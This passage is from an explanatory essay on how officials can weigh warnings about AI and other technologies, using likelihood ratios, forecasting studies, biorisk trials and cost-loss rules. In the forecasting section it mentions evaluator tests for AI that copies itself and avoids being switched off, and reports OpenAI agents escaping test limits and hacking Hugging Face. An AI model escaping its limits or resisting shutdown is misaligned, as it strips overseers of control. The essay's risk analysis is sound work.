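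The counts miss many deepfakes because journalists see public posts but not private messages, and a deepfake can change votes without going viral. But even if *Wired* missed nine out of ten, there would have been only about 780 deepfakes in a year when around half the world's population lived in countries holding elections.

Precautions may explain part of the quiet year, but probably not most of it. American regulators banned AI voices in automated calls in February 2024, and large technology companies promised to detect and label fakes, but most of the tools were still easy to get and nothing stopped people from lying in older ways. An official could reasonably score the 2024 alarm as 0.1 or 0.2 of a true warning. That score covers only that year's elections and tools, and later fakes are better and cheaper.

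### Alarms about a particular model

Critics complain that AI safety advocates keep saying the next model is dangerous and it keeps turning out fine. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI said that people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam, and at first released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, headlines had turned OpenAI's warning into a story about an AI that was too dangerous to release.

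As with the rat preventers in the previous section, we have to ask whether the delay prevented harm or whether there was none to prevent. In August 2019, two graduate students published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, three months before OpenAI released the original. Anyone who wanted to write spam with it could have done so, and no wave of spam followed. So the delay probably prevented very little, and the warning about that model was close to a false alarm. But OpenAI had claimed only that misuse was possible, and researchers lost nine months of access to a model that would soon be obsolete. People do now use much stronger models for spam and impersonation, so OpenAI could have been right about where the technology was going even if it was wrong about GPT-2.

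The alarm over GPT-2 is also weak evidence against people who worry about extinction, because nobody at OpenAI had said that the model might kill anyone. In 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", since new systems kept coming out and the world had not ended. That counts against the advocates only if they had predicted that those systems would end the world.

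In early 2025 a writer who shares the advocates' fears looked into whether they had cried wolf. The writer checked several published accusations, and none cited a specific prediction that had failed. The writer then asked people on Twitter for dated predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that qualified.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the writer's followers were sympathetic, and the writer admits to setting a high bar. If a handful of failed predictions existed, a rough guess is that such a search had a 30% chance of missing them all. If none existed, it was certain to find nothing. The likelihood ratio is then about 3 in the advocates' favour, which should shift an official's view slightly towards theirs.

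The writer also conceded several points to the critics. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations as possible threats to humanity's existence and called for strict rules for them. Meta had already published a model above the lower limit, so the proposal covered systems that anybody could download and that had caused no disaster. A protest group, StopAI, reportedly said that every model above the same limit risked causing extinction, then later removed the claim from its website. The writer couldn't confirm this. If true, it is the clearest false alarm the search found, though the group had claimed only a risk of extinction.

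The writer's most useful concession was that people are right to be suspicious of undated warnings, such as those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone but refuses to predict when. The writer instead gave a date that officials can check, accepting that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity had appeared within ten years, by 2035, it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf.

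Safety advocates so far have hardly any track record on particular models. An official who discounts their next warning because the last ones failed is relying on failures that nobody has listed. Advocates who say the movement has never been wrong overlook that its members rarely made claims that could have been proven wrong by now. Claims about a new model therefore have to be judged mostly by tests of that model, including the claims about hacking abilities that Anthropic partly bases its restrictions on its Mythos models on.

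### Do institutions set the pace?

Over the last five years, AI systems have usually improved faster than forecasters expected, while the effects on jobs and elections have been smaller than the alarms suggested. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI will transform society, but that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

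The history of job alarms fits this well, and so does radiology, where insurers and payment rules kept doctors in work while the software got better. Surveyed AI researchers seem to agree. In the survey that put machines outperforming people at every task in 2047, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. (The wording of such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, but not by 69.)

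Revenue doesn't fit this explanation as well. If organisations were slow to change, forecasters should have overestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow, but they underestimated it by about half in 2025. Todd reports that workers were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that buying a tool is much quicker than reorganising a firm around it, and that only reorganising leads to job losses. That's reasonable, and if it's right, firms that have used AI for years and rebuilt their work around it should show job losses before firms that bought it last month. If they don't, something else is holding back AI's effects on jobs.

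AI may have replaced few workers so far because it still can't do the messy parts of their jobs, rather than because institutions are slow to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with a checkable answer and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. If capability is the limit, it could disappear with the next few models. Both explanations fit the record so far of excellent test scores and few lost jobs, but they imply very different things about the next five years. An official who plans to wait for institutions to slow AI down is assuming that capability isn't the main limit. Evidence that agents had started to do well on long, open-ended work would be a good reason to give the job alarms more weight.

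The argument also applies to some harms better than others. An employer who wants to replace its accountants with AI has to deal with auditors, unions and customers, but a criminal who wants to break into the employer's computers doesn't. A model can also help a novice make a weapon without any institution changing first, which was one of the things forecasters underestimated in 2025. Slow institutions delay protection as well, because it depends on governments and on the hospitals and water companies that would have to install new defences. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this, since they call for far more work on making society resilient.

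An official can use this record to adjust separate estimates of capability and impact, as in the first section. The example there gave a 60% chance that a dangerous capability would arrive within two years and a 25% chance that serious harm would follow, or 15% overall. If the capability forecast came from a general panel that hadn't yet adjusted for its past underestimates, the official might raise the 60% to 75%. If the harm is mass unemployment, which depends on thousands of firms reorganising, the official might also lower the 25% to 15%, and the overall probability falls to about 11%. If a few people could cause the harm with the model on their own, there is no reason to lower the 25%, and the overall probability rises to about 19%. The sizes of both adjustments are guesses, but the history of AI forecasts supports their direction.

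## Weighing new evidence and the motives of whoever presents it

By Bayes' rule, how strong the evidence must be to overcome an official's doubts about a warning depends on the prior, the probability the official gave the warning before seeing that evidence. If the prior is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 makes the warning as likely to be true as false. If the prior is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, and reaching 50% takes a ratio of 99.

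| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 |
| 10% | none | 9 |

A likelihood ratio of 99 is about as high as that of the blood test in the first section, and evidence about a new technology is rarely that strong. People who believe a warning usually try to show that the evidence fits the danger. An official with a low prior should care more about how often the same evidence would appear if there were no danger.

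Several weaker pieces of evidence can have the same effect as one strong piece. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 raises the official's estimate from 1% to 10%, and a second piece with a ratio of 9 raises it to 50%. But the two pieces must be independent. Three scientists who all rely on the same experiment provide only one piece of evidence.

### What a warning costs the person who gives it

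A warning is evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio too. Imagine a campaign group that speaks out against 95 of every 100 technologies that turn out to be dangerous, and 90 of every 100 that don't. Its warnings have a ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06, and would raise an official's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 10.5%. The group may be sincere, and it may be right about this technology, but the official can't tell that from its warning. Its silence would be more informative, because it stays quiet about 5 of every 100 dangerous technologies and 10 of every 100 harmless ones. That is a ratio of 0.5, which would roughly halve the official's estimate.

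If engineers who would lose well-paid jobs by speaking out do so in 20 of every 100 dangerous cases and 1 of every 100 harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the same 10% prior probability of danger rises to 69%. The prospect of losing their jobs matters only because it discourages false alarms. It doesn't make the engineers any better at judging the danger, so a sincere warning can still be wrong.

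Companies can gain from alarming people. Consultants who warned about the year 2000 problem also sold the repairs. An AI company that calls its next model dangerously powerful is also telling investors and customers that the model is powerful, and strict rules may hurt its smaller rivals more than they hurt the company. Critics have accused Anthropic of exactly this kind of marketing over its Mythos models. On the other hand, a company that calls its own product dangerous invites regulators and lawsuits, so its motives pull in both directions. It helps to look at what the company gave up. Keeping a finished product off the market costs a lot of money, while a frightening paragraph in a launch announcement costs almost nothing. (OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is somewhere near the cheap end, because the company wasn't selling the model.)

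Companies can also gain from reassuring people, and this is better documented. Hansen and Tickner, who checked the 88 accusations of needless regulation, cite leaked documents showing that some regulated firms had recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. The firm would have produced a statement from such a scientist whether or not the product was safe, so the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1, and ten of them are no better than one. An official who discounts a campaigner's alarm for this reason has to discount the manufacturer's reassurance as well.

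Governments can create the same problem for themselves. In March 1976, before starting the swine flu vaccinations, President Ford met the country's leading influenza experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead. According to Hansen and Tickner, many of the scientists felt that the discussion was a formality and that Ford had already decided. If the panel would have voted yes in any case, he learned very little from its unanimity. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, of whom four had only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. Though six volunteers is a small number, this was better evidence because the results didn't depend on what anybody at the meeting wanted.

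Warnings from insiders deserve special attention because insiders can see things that outsiders can't. But a large company has so many insiders that it will nearly always employ somebody who is alarmed. Suppose that in a year when nothing is wrong, each of a firm's 2,000 staff has a 0.1% chance of going public with a warning. The chance that at least one does so is 86%. If something is badly wrong and each person's chance rises to 0.5%, at least one warning is almost certain, but that is only about 1.2 times as likely as when nothing is wrong. Five or more warnings have a probability of about 5% if nothing is wrong and 97% if something is, which makes them about 18 times as likely. This assumes that the five people decided separately. If they are friends who left together after one argument with the management, their warnings are much weaker evidence.

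The motives of whoever gives a warning matter most when an official has only that person's word. If an insider brings documents, the official can check them, and it matters much less whether the insider has a grudge, a book deal or a job at a rival firm.

### Kinds of evidence

The same test can be used to rank kinds of evidence. The more easily a type of evidence can appear when there is no danger, the less it should persuade a doubtful official. The table is ordered from weakest to strongest.

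| Evidence | How it can appear without a real danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument alone | Clever people can argue persuasively for false conclusions | Grey goo |
| Expert opinion | Experts share teachers, friends and blind spots | The 1976 influenza panel |
| A calculation others can check | An input or an assumption is wrong | Early estimates of ozone loss |
| A controlled demonstration | The laboratory differs from the world outside | An AI model outscoring virologists on a test |
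| Independent replication | Both teams made the same mistake | British work on uranium in 1940 and 1941 |
| Harm in the field | Something else caused the harm | The Antarctic ozone hole |

An argument alone is the weakest kind of evidence because only another argument can expose its mistakes. Long arguments are especially weak. If a conclusion depends on five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is only 33%.

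Expert opinion is better, since experts know facts that never make it into the argument, and Mazur found that warnings from recognised scientific institutions came true more often than others. But an official can't see how the experts reached their view. Hostile strangers can check a calculation for errors, and if many have done so and found nothing serious, the official has evidence that no number of expert signatures could provide.

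A controlled demonstration, such as an experiment in which a model breaks into a computer, proves that the thing is possible. It doesn't show that the same thing will happen outside the laboratory, or that the experimenters reported all their failed attempts. If another team with different funders and equipment gets the same result, the original team is much less likely to have made an error or fooled itself.

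Harm in the field is the most convincing evidence, but it arrives last. Officials who have been embarrassed by false alarms are often tempted to wait for it. Waiting for the first few cases may be reasonable if the harm is small and repeated, as with a faulty brake. But if the first case could be a catastrophe, an official who insists on this kind of evidence will act too late to prevent it.

The ranking describes typical cases, and a good calculation can be worth more than a sloppy experiment. It still helps in deciding what evidence to ask for next. An official who has only an argument can ask someone to turn it into a calculation, which is usually cheap.

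### From a letter to a bomb programme

The American government's response to the atomic bomb followed this order fairly closely. The letter that Szilard and Einstein drafted for President Roosevelt in August 1939 described a chain reaction in uranium as probable but a bomb as much less certain. It said that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but that such bombs might be too heavy for an aircraft.

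An adviser delivered Einstein's letter about uranium to Roosevelt in October 1939, and Roosevelt set up a small committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller later recalled that at the first meeting an army officer scoffed that the army had offered a reward to anybody who could kill a tethered goat with a death ray, and that the goat was still healthy. The officer was reasoning from base rates, which was reasonable because inventors had been offering armies miracle weapons for decades. The committee approved $6,000 for experiments.

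Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt was an argument backed by famous names. Physicists had discovered only months earlier that uranium atoms could split, and some would probably have written to the president whether or not a practical bomb was possible. Einstein had not worked on the subject. Leo Szilard, who helped write the letter, feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and he also needed money for his own experiments. These facts didn't make the letter wrong, but they made it only modest evidence that a practical bomb was possible.

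In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had fled the Nazis and were working in Birmingham, calculated the missing number, which was how much uranium a bomb would need if it used only the rare form, uranium-235. A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it and release more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The smallest lump in which the reaction keeps going is called the critical mass, and physicists can estimate it from how far a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus. Earlier estimates, mostly for ordinary uranium, had run to tonnes, but Frisch and Peierls got about 600 grams.

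The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times as much. The conclusion that mattered still held, because an aircraft could carry either amount. And because the memorandum set out its reasoning, other people could find and correct the wrong input.

Britain set up a committee of physicists, known as the MAUD Committee, to do that. Over the next 15 months, teams at Liverpool, Oxford and elsewhere measured how readily uranium-235 splits and worked out how to separate it from ordinary uranium. The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible with about 11 kilograms, that it would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the first could be ready by the end of 1943. (All three figures turned out to be too low or too early.)

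Briggs received the British findings and locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had worked with Frisch and Peierls, flew to the United States in August 1941 and discovered that Briggs's own committee had not seen them. He then travelled the country telling American scientists about them. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took the case to Roosevelt in October, and the president approved a much larger effort. The programme eventually cost about $2 billion.

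Made-up ratios show how these steps could have moved a sceptical adviser who began by giving a usable wartime bomb a 2% chance.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein and Szilard's letter | 3 | 6% |
| Frisch and Peierls's calculation | 5 | 23% |
| The MAUD Committee's tests | 10 | 75% |

On figures like these, a committee and some money for experiments was a defensible answer to the letter. The committee's mistake was then to wait for more evidence instead of looking for it. Frisch and Peierls needed no secret data or special equipment for their calculation, and Briggs's committee could have asked somebody to do the same one in the autumn of 1939. When evidence did arrive, Briggs put it away. Discounting a warning because it comes with little evidence is reasonable only if someone is trying to get more.

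### Twenty-two people who could not agree

People disagree about how dangerous AI is and also about what would settle the question, whereas everybody agreed on what would settle it for the atomic bomb. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought two groups of 11 together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed about the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

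The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement, so its members were probably more worried than a typical AI researcher. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years.

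After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take the risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the institute's larger 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion moved neither side much, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

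Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because both groups could summarise the other's case accurately. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is extremely hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Some of the concerned participants answered the first argument by saying that survival also needs many things to go right. This is a problem for anyone who multiplies probabilities along a chain of steps, because the answer depends on which outcome they treat as the default.

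The participants also proposed events that might happen by 2030, and estimated how each would change their minds. The table gives the medians for some of these events. The sceptics' initial estimate was about 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
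| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes a disaster, then one about ten times larger within three years | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
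| Experts agree on a solution in principle to making AI safe | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous maths problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The sceptics would become more worried if they saw an AI do something dangerous, or if people like themselves became worried. A theoretical solution to AI safety would greatly reassure the concerned group but make no difference to the sceptics, because the theory had never worried them. Economic growth, a popular topic in public debate, made no difference to the median person in either group.

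The event in the top row did the most to narrow the gap between the two sides. It is a conclusion reached by ARC Evals (now called METR), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or by any similar project. That conclusion would move the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of 10. This is strong evidence by ordinary standards, but getting from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% takes a ratio of about 210.

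The expected effect on the disagreement is even smaller, because the sceptics think there is only a 1% chance that the evaluators will find those abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants under false names. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who is concerned, puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators find those abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake hardly moves, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If they find nothing by the end of 2030, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. When the two outcomes are weighted by how likely the pair think they are, the expected gap is only a little over one point smaller, or about 5%. Most of that reduction comes from Yael lowering her estimate if the evaluators find nothing.

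No question could have been expected to move the sceptics much further. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If Blake thought there was a good chance of seeing evidence that would justify 20%, Blake's estimate would already be higher than 0.2%. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%. So the small number doesn't mean that sceptics are closed to evidence, since they would respond to the right kind but don't expect to see it.

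Most of the argument was about things that no test in this decade can settle. The two groups put the chance of a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in human well-being, at 30% and 40%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. *Why They Disagree*, which analyses interviews on a popular podcast, finds the same pattern. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, agree about what the technology can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

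The next impressive demonstration is therefore unlikely to settle the argument, but officials don't need it to. They may be able to judge a warning about the next three years on evidence that both sides accept, even when the argument about 2100 can't be settled that way.

By December 2026, only the mathematics event in the table had clearly happened. The sceptics had given it a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and the concerned group 10%, so it should have been impressive. But both groups had said in advance that it would barely change their view of the danger, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried. METR does not appear to have concluded that any model can do all three things in the top row. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face got part of the way, but escaping a test is easier than surviving a determined attempt to switch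 the system off.

These forecasts also depended heavily on how long participants had to think. Given ten minutes to consider the two escalating disasters, the median concerned participant said such events would raise the risk to 37%. Given an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than their initial estimate. Some reasoned that disasters of that size would frighten governments into acting.

### A threshold that fell years early

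The institute's work on biological weapons has produced clearer results, because the answers to its questions would be known sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 things that large language models (LLMs) might become able to do. If a model matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 5.

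Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post introducing the test, reports that virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test and beat 94% of the experts on matched questions. The institute thinks models have probably also reached another of its thresholds, giving strong answers to long questions about making biological weapons.

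Taken at face value, the test result should have made the experts five times as worried. But a high score on a written test shows knowledge, and making a virus also takes manual skill, patience and cells that stay alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless one. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Neither group received instructions.

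In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the intermediate steps. The pooled estimate of the benefit on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

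Before the results were out, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the AI group was 27%, five times the true figure. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, at 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16%. Experts had earlier underestimated how well AI would do on a test of virology, and here they overestimated how much it would help an untrained person in a laboratory.

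The trial is very strong evidence against the specific forecast. Four successes among 77 people is roughly 200,000 times more probable if the true success rate is 6.6%, the rate without AI, than if it is 27%. Yet when the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

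That small shift is reasonable. The likelihood ratio of 200,000 applies to a narrow claim about beginners with eight weeks and the models of mid-2025. The outbreak estimate also covers trained biologists, laboratory accidents, better models and people with more time, and the trial provides little evidence about those. An official should therefore check that strong evidence supports the whole warning and not just one part of it. A spectacular demonstration of a dangerous ability may also support only one part.

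The forecasters said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. They thought that result unlikely, and expected the AI group to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Given how the same kinds of experts did on the virology test, an official might want to see the repeat before relying on those figures.

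People's answers about what would change their minds may also be unreliable. The experts in the July 2025 study said the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after that had happened, about a slightly broader set of outbreaks, and the median was still 0.3%. The panels were different, and some of the later forecasters may not have known about the test result, so this doesn't prove that anybody abandoned an earlier estimate. But the gap is hard to explain if the 1.5% was a considered view. Possibly the test stopped looking like a good measure of danger once a model had passed it.

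Dismissing a test after seeing its result is sometimes fair, since a test can turn out to measure less than people hoped, but it can also be a way to avoid ever changing one's mind. The easiest protection is to write down, before the result arrives, what evidence would count and what probability it would justify. An official who said in 2024 that a model beating virologists would raise the risk fivefold could still decide in 2025 that the test was a poor one, but would have to point to a flaw that nobody could have seen in 2024.

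## Setting the probability at which acting pays

An official who has weighed the evidence for a warning still has to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for this decision, for example to advise fruit growers when to act on a frost forecast.

Suppose that heating an orchard costs £500 a night and prevents a frost from destroying £10,000 of blossom. If the chance of frost is 17%, a grower who leaves the heaters off loses an average of £1,700 a night. Lighting them is therefore much cheaper, even though there is no frost on about five nights in six.

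Write C for the cost of acting, L for the loss that acting prevents, and p for the probability of the harm. Acting costs C, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, and dividing both sides by L gives the cost–loss rule:

act when p > C/L

For the orchard, C/L is 500/10,000, so the grower should light the heaters whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

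L is often smaller than the whole harm, because few precautions work perfectly. If the heaters save only half the blossom, L is £5,000 and the threshold rises to 10%. If they save none, L is zero and they aren't worth lighting, whatever the forecast.

### One warning and two decisions

In a hypothetical case, a retailer and a government ministry receive a warning that within a month, criminals will use a newly discovered flaw in common server software to attack most of the firms that run it. Both examine the evidence and put the probability at 2%.

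The retailer can install the patch tonight or wait for its monthly maintenance. Installing it tonight costs £30,000 in overtime, lost sales and the risk that a hurried patch breaks something. An attack would cost £4 million, and the patch would prevent about three-quarters of that, or £3 million. The ministry is considering an emergency rule requiring every firm to patch within 48 hours. The rule would cost the economy £400 million, because many firms would have to hire contractors at short notice. It would prevent only £2 billion of losses, because careful firms like the retailer would patch anyway.

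| | Retailer patches tonight | Ministry orders everyone to patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | £30,000 | £400 million |
| Loss that acting prevents | £3 million | £2 billion |
| Threshold | 1% | 20% |
| Average saving if p is 2% | £60,000 | £40 million |
| Average saving if p is 25% | £750,000 | £500 million |

At 2%, the retailer should patch and the ministry shouldn't issue the order, even though they agree about the danger. A narrower order might still pass the test. If the ministry ordered only hospitals and water companies to patch, at a cost of £10 million, and that prevented £1 billion of losses, its threshold would also be 1%.

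The retailer's managers may find this result hard to accept, because 49 out of every 50 such warnings will come to nothing. Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, writes on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than turning out for a false alarm, it is worth turning out for up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. The retailer's ratio is the same, since a hundred emergency patches cost £3 million, as much as preventing one attack saves. At a probability of 2%, the retailer would patch 50 times on average for each real attack, spending £1.5 million to save £3 million.

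The threshold should be lower still if the retailer couldn't survive losing £3 million. People buy fire insurance for this reason, even though insurers collect more in premiums than they pay out.

When the loss is human life, a government needs to put a value on a life before it can use the rule. American policymakers use about $10 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates that, at that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of American GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, even if the government gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

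Spending 1% of GDP for one year comes to a little under $1,000 a person. It pays for itself if it lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 1%, the money has to remove only a hundredth of that risk. But nobody has measured how much safety any given sum would buy, and estimates of the risk itself differ enormously.

### What waiting is worth

So far the rule has treated each decision as now or never, but an official can often wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that being able to wait has value of its own when one of the choices is irreversible. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't do the reverse. If it may soon learn more about what the valley is worth, it should demand more than a small expected profit before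 flooding it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding.

Irreversibility can be a reason either to wait or to act early on a warning. By waiting, a government avoids spending money it cannot recover on a precaution that may prove needless, but it also risks harm that nobody can repair.

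Suppose a safety rule costs £1 billion, none of it recoverable, and would prevent an £8 billion loss that has a 20% chance of happening. Acting now gains 20% × £8 billion − £1 billion, or £0.6 billion on average. But suppose a year of testing would show whether the danger is real, and no harm can occur during that year. The government can then wait and pay for the rule only if it is needed, for an average gain of 20% × £7 billion, or £1.4 billion. Waiting is better by £0.8 billion, because it has an 80% chance of saving the whole £1 billion.

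If the danger is real, though, it may cause harm before the tests finish. For each of three sizes of loss, the table gives the highest chance of this at which the government should still wait.

| Loss the rule prevents | Average gain from acting now | Average gain from waiting, if no harm comes first | Wait only if the chance of harm coming first is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 billion | £0.6 billion | £1.4 billion | 57% |
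| £20 billion | £3 billion | £3.8 billion | 21% |
| £100 billion | £19 billion | £19.8 billion | 4% |

Waiting saves the same £0.8 billion in every row, but the cost of acting too late grows with the loss. A government facing a £100 billion loss should act now unless it is almost sure that the danger is at least a year away.

Waiting can also be a mistake when the test is slow. In the £20 billion case, suppose that a real danger has a 20% chance of striking each year. A one-year test is barely worth waiting for. If the test takes three years, the chance that a real danger strikes first is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%, and the government should act now. If nobody is running a test, waiting only delays action.

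All of this assumes that the harm is permanent. If officials could repair most of it afterwards, acting late would do much less damage and they could justify waiting longer.

### Adopting a technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. There is some probability that the new technology will be disastrous, for example by making cyberattacks much worse. If it is, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, where it may be impossible to remove language models from classrooms even if they harm learning.

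An industry should switch when

yearly gain from the new technology > chance of disaster that year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

This is the cost–loss rule applied to adoption, with the gain from switching as the cost of holding back. The chance of disaster falls with each year that passes without one. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at the start, and that a disastrous technology would be found out at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster the probability is about 8%, and after twenty it is about 3%. So the industries where a disaster would do least damage should switch first, and others should follow. Under the conditions Acemoglu and Lensman consider reasonable, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

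They also find that if a disaster would be very damaging, a technology that improves faster should usually spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and people would still get them.

In this model, unregulated companies may adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-made disinformation that was terrible for democracy. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If that isn't feasible, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may help to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

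The argument depends heavily on how people learn about the danger. In the model, they learn at the same speed however few industries have adopted the technology, which Acemoglu and Lensman assume mostly for simplicity. If people discover a technology's harms mainly by using it, restricting its use also slows the learning, and a decade without visible harm is poor evidence of safety when there were few users. The model also assumes that any disaster would outweigh the technology's benefits, so no industry carries on and accepts the damage.

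Other economists see less reason to hold technology back. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance in many scenarios. The best approach depends on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. Liability suits harms that a court can price and a company can afford, but a company that caused a national disaster would go bankrupt. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between releasing an algorithm at once and testing it in a restricted setting first, and then use what they learn to release or withdraw it. Testing gives officials the information they would otherwise wait for, while exposing few people.

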